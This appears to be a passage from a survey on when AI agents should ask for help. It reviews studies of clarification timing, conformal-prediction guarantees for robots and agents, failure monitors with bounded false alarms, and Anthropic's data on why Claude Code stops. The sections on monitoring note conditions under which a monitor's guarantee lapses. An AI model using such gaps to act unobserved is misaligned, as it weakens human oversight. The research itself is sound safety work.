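The best time to ask depends on what the agent doesn't know. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the run, expressed as a percentage of the usual length of a run with full instructions. The table gives the share of tool-use tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

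| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An answer about the goal recovered nearly all of the loss if it came early and nothing if it came late. Gulati and colleagues describe information about the data as useful until about the halfway point, but by the 30% point the gain was only 0.03, which is small for samples of at most 28. They also conclude that answers after the midpoint lead to worse results than no answer. Their coding results contradict this for missing constraints, because the success rate was 0.56 without the constraint, 0.81 when the agent learned it at the 10% point and 0.68 when it learned it at the 90% point.

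When models decided for themselves whether to ask for help, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A single confidence score can't show whether an agent should ask for clarification, because a hard choice and an unclear request both lower it. At each step, Matsnev had agents separately rate their confidence in the next action and how much the request left open. If the second rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask. Matsnev tested this on versions of ALFWorld and WebShop in which about half the requests lacked a detail. An agent that asked about one of these requests received the full version.

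Matsnev scored the questions by F1, counting a question as correct if the request lacked a detail. Averaged over five models, the two-number method scored 0.68 on ALFWorld and 0.46 on WebShop, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for a single confidence score. An agent that asks every time would score about 0.67, which makes these gains less impressive. The method identified unclear requests better than chance on ALFWorld (about 68% correct) but not on WebShop (about 49%).

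Better questions also didn't lead to more completed tasks. Across Matsnev's five benchmarks, average success was 28.6% with a single confidence score, 27.8% when the agent could also see its earlier scores, and 27.0% with the two-number method. Matsnev calls this capability dilution and suggests that assessing the request uses up reasoning the agent needs for the task. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was clear and very little about its action. But the decline could be due to chance, because each average comes from at most 2,500 runs and the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points if the runs are treated as independent.

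### Guarantees for a whole run

A developer may want a firm limit on how often an agent goes wrong without asking for help. Conformal prediction provides such limits by comparing a new case with past cases whose right answers are known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents an early example, KnowNo, a system for robots built around a language model.

The model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave the right step in each of 400 past scenarios. For a success rate of 85%, they set the cutoff so that the right step passed in slightly more than 85% of these scenarios. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every step that passes the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

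The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the new case could equally well have come at any position in the series of past cases. The steps of a run aren't exchangeable, because the robot's actions affect the situations it meets later. Calibrating each step separately therefore gives no guarantee for the whole run, as Lin and colleagues point out. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being covered, all 30 steps of a run would be covered only about 21% of the time.

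Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole sequence of steps as one case and recording the lowest probability the model gave to the right step anywhere in it. This works because the robot stays in situations that the calibration covered as long as it chooses correctly or a person corrects it. The quadratic bound could use the expert's error rate up to the first mistake for the same reason. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes the surroundings accurately, which was not true of the failed migration.

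In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 92% of the trials, so it had little independence under the guarantee.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, limit false alarms instead. Their method takes the scores that any failure predictor gives to a run's steps and computes

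$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $g_t$ is the estimated chance of success given all scores up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the overall success rate. $M_t$ grows as evidence of failure builds up. If 80% of runs succeed, an estimate of 0.30 gives $M_t \approx 9$ and an estimate of 0.15 gives $M_t \approx 23$. If the estimates were exact, an alarm at 20 would go off in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they lasted.

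Because the estimates aren't exact, the researchers set the threshold using the highest value of $M_t$ in each successful calibration run. Limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 such runs. On HotpotQA, with false alarms limited to 40%, the method flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones. Applying the limit directly to the raw scores flagged 60% of successful runs. Recalibrating the step scores didn't reliably keep false alarms within the limit either, because a monitor that checks at every step has many chances to raise one.

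This guarantee holds even though the agent influences its own inputs, because it influenced them in the same way during the calibration runs. A new model or a different mix of tasks invalidates the guarantee. The monitor's own interventions can too, because after a rollback the rest of the run no longer resembles the calibration runs. The limit on false alarms is also an average, so most of them could occur on hard tasks.

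Newer methods try to allow for such changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to account for the shift that a new policy causes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) limits the error rate at every point in time, counting only the cases where the model acts, while reinforcement learning keeps updating it. According to Lin and colleagues, guarantees under shifts that the agent itself causes are still an open problem.

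### What makes deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best public data on how often agents stop in real use, and why. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

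The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). Most of these stops were for something only the user could provide, and none of the listed reasons was a prediction that the run would fail.

Users interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). More experienced users approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%.

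These data don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. A Claude model also classified why Claude stopped, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons. Training probably explains some of the pattern, because Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming, while trying to avoid an agent that stops at every possible question.

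In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Requiring a person to approve actions this rare would take little time and would work even when the agent is confidently wrong.
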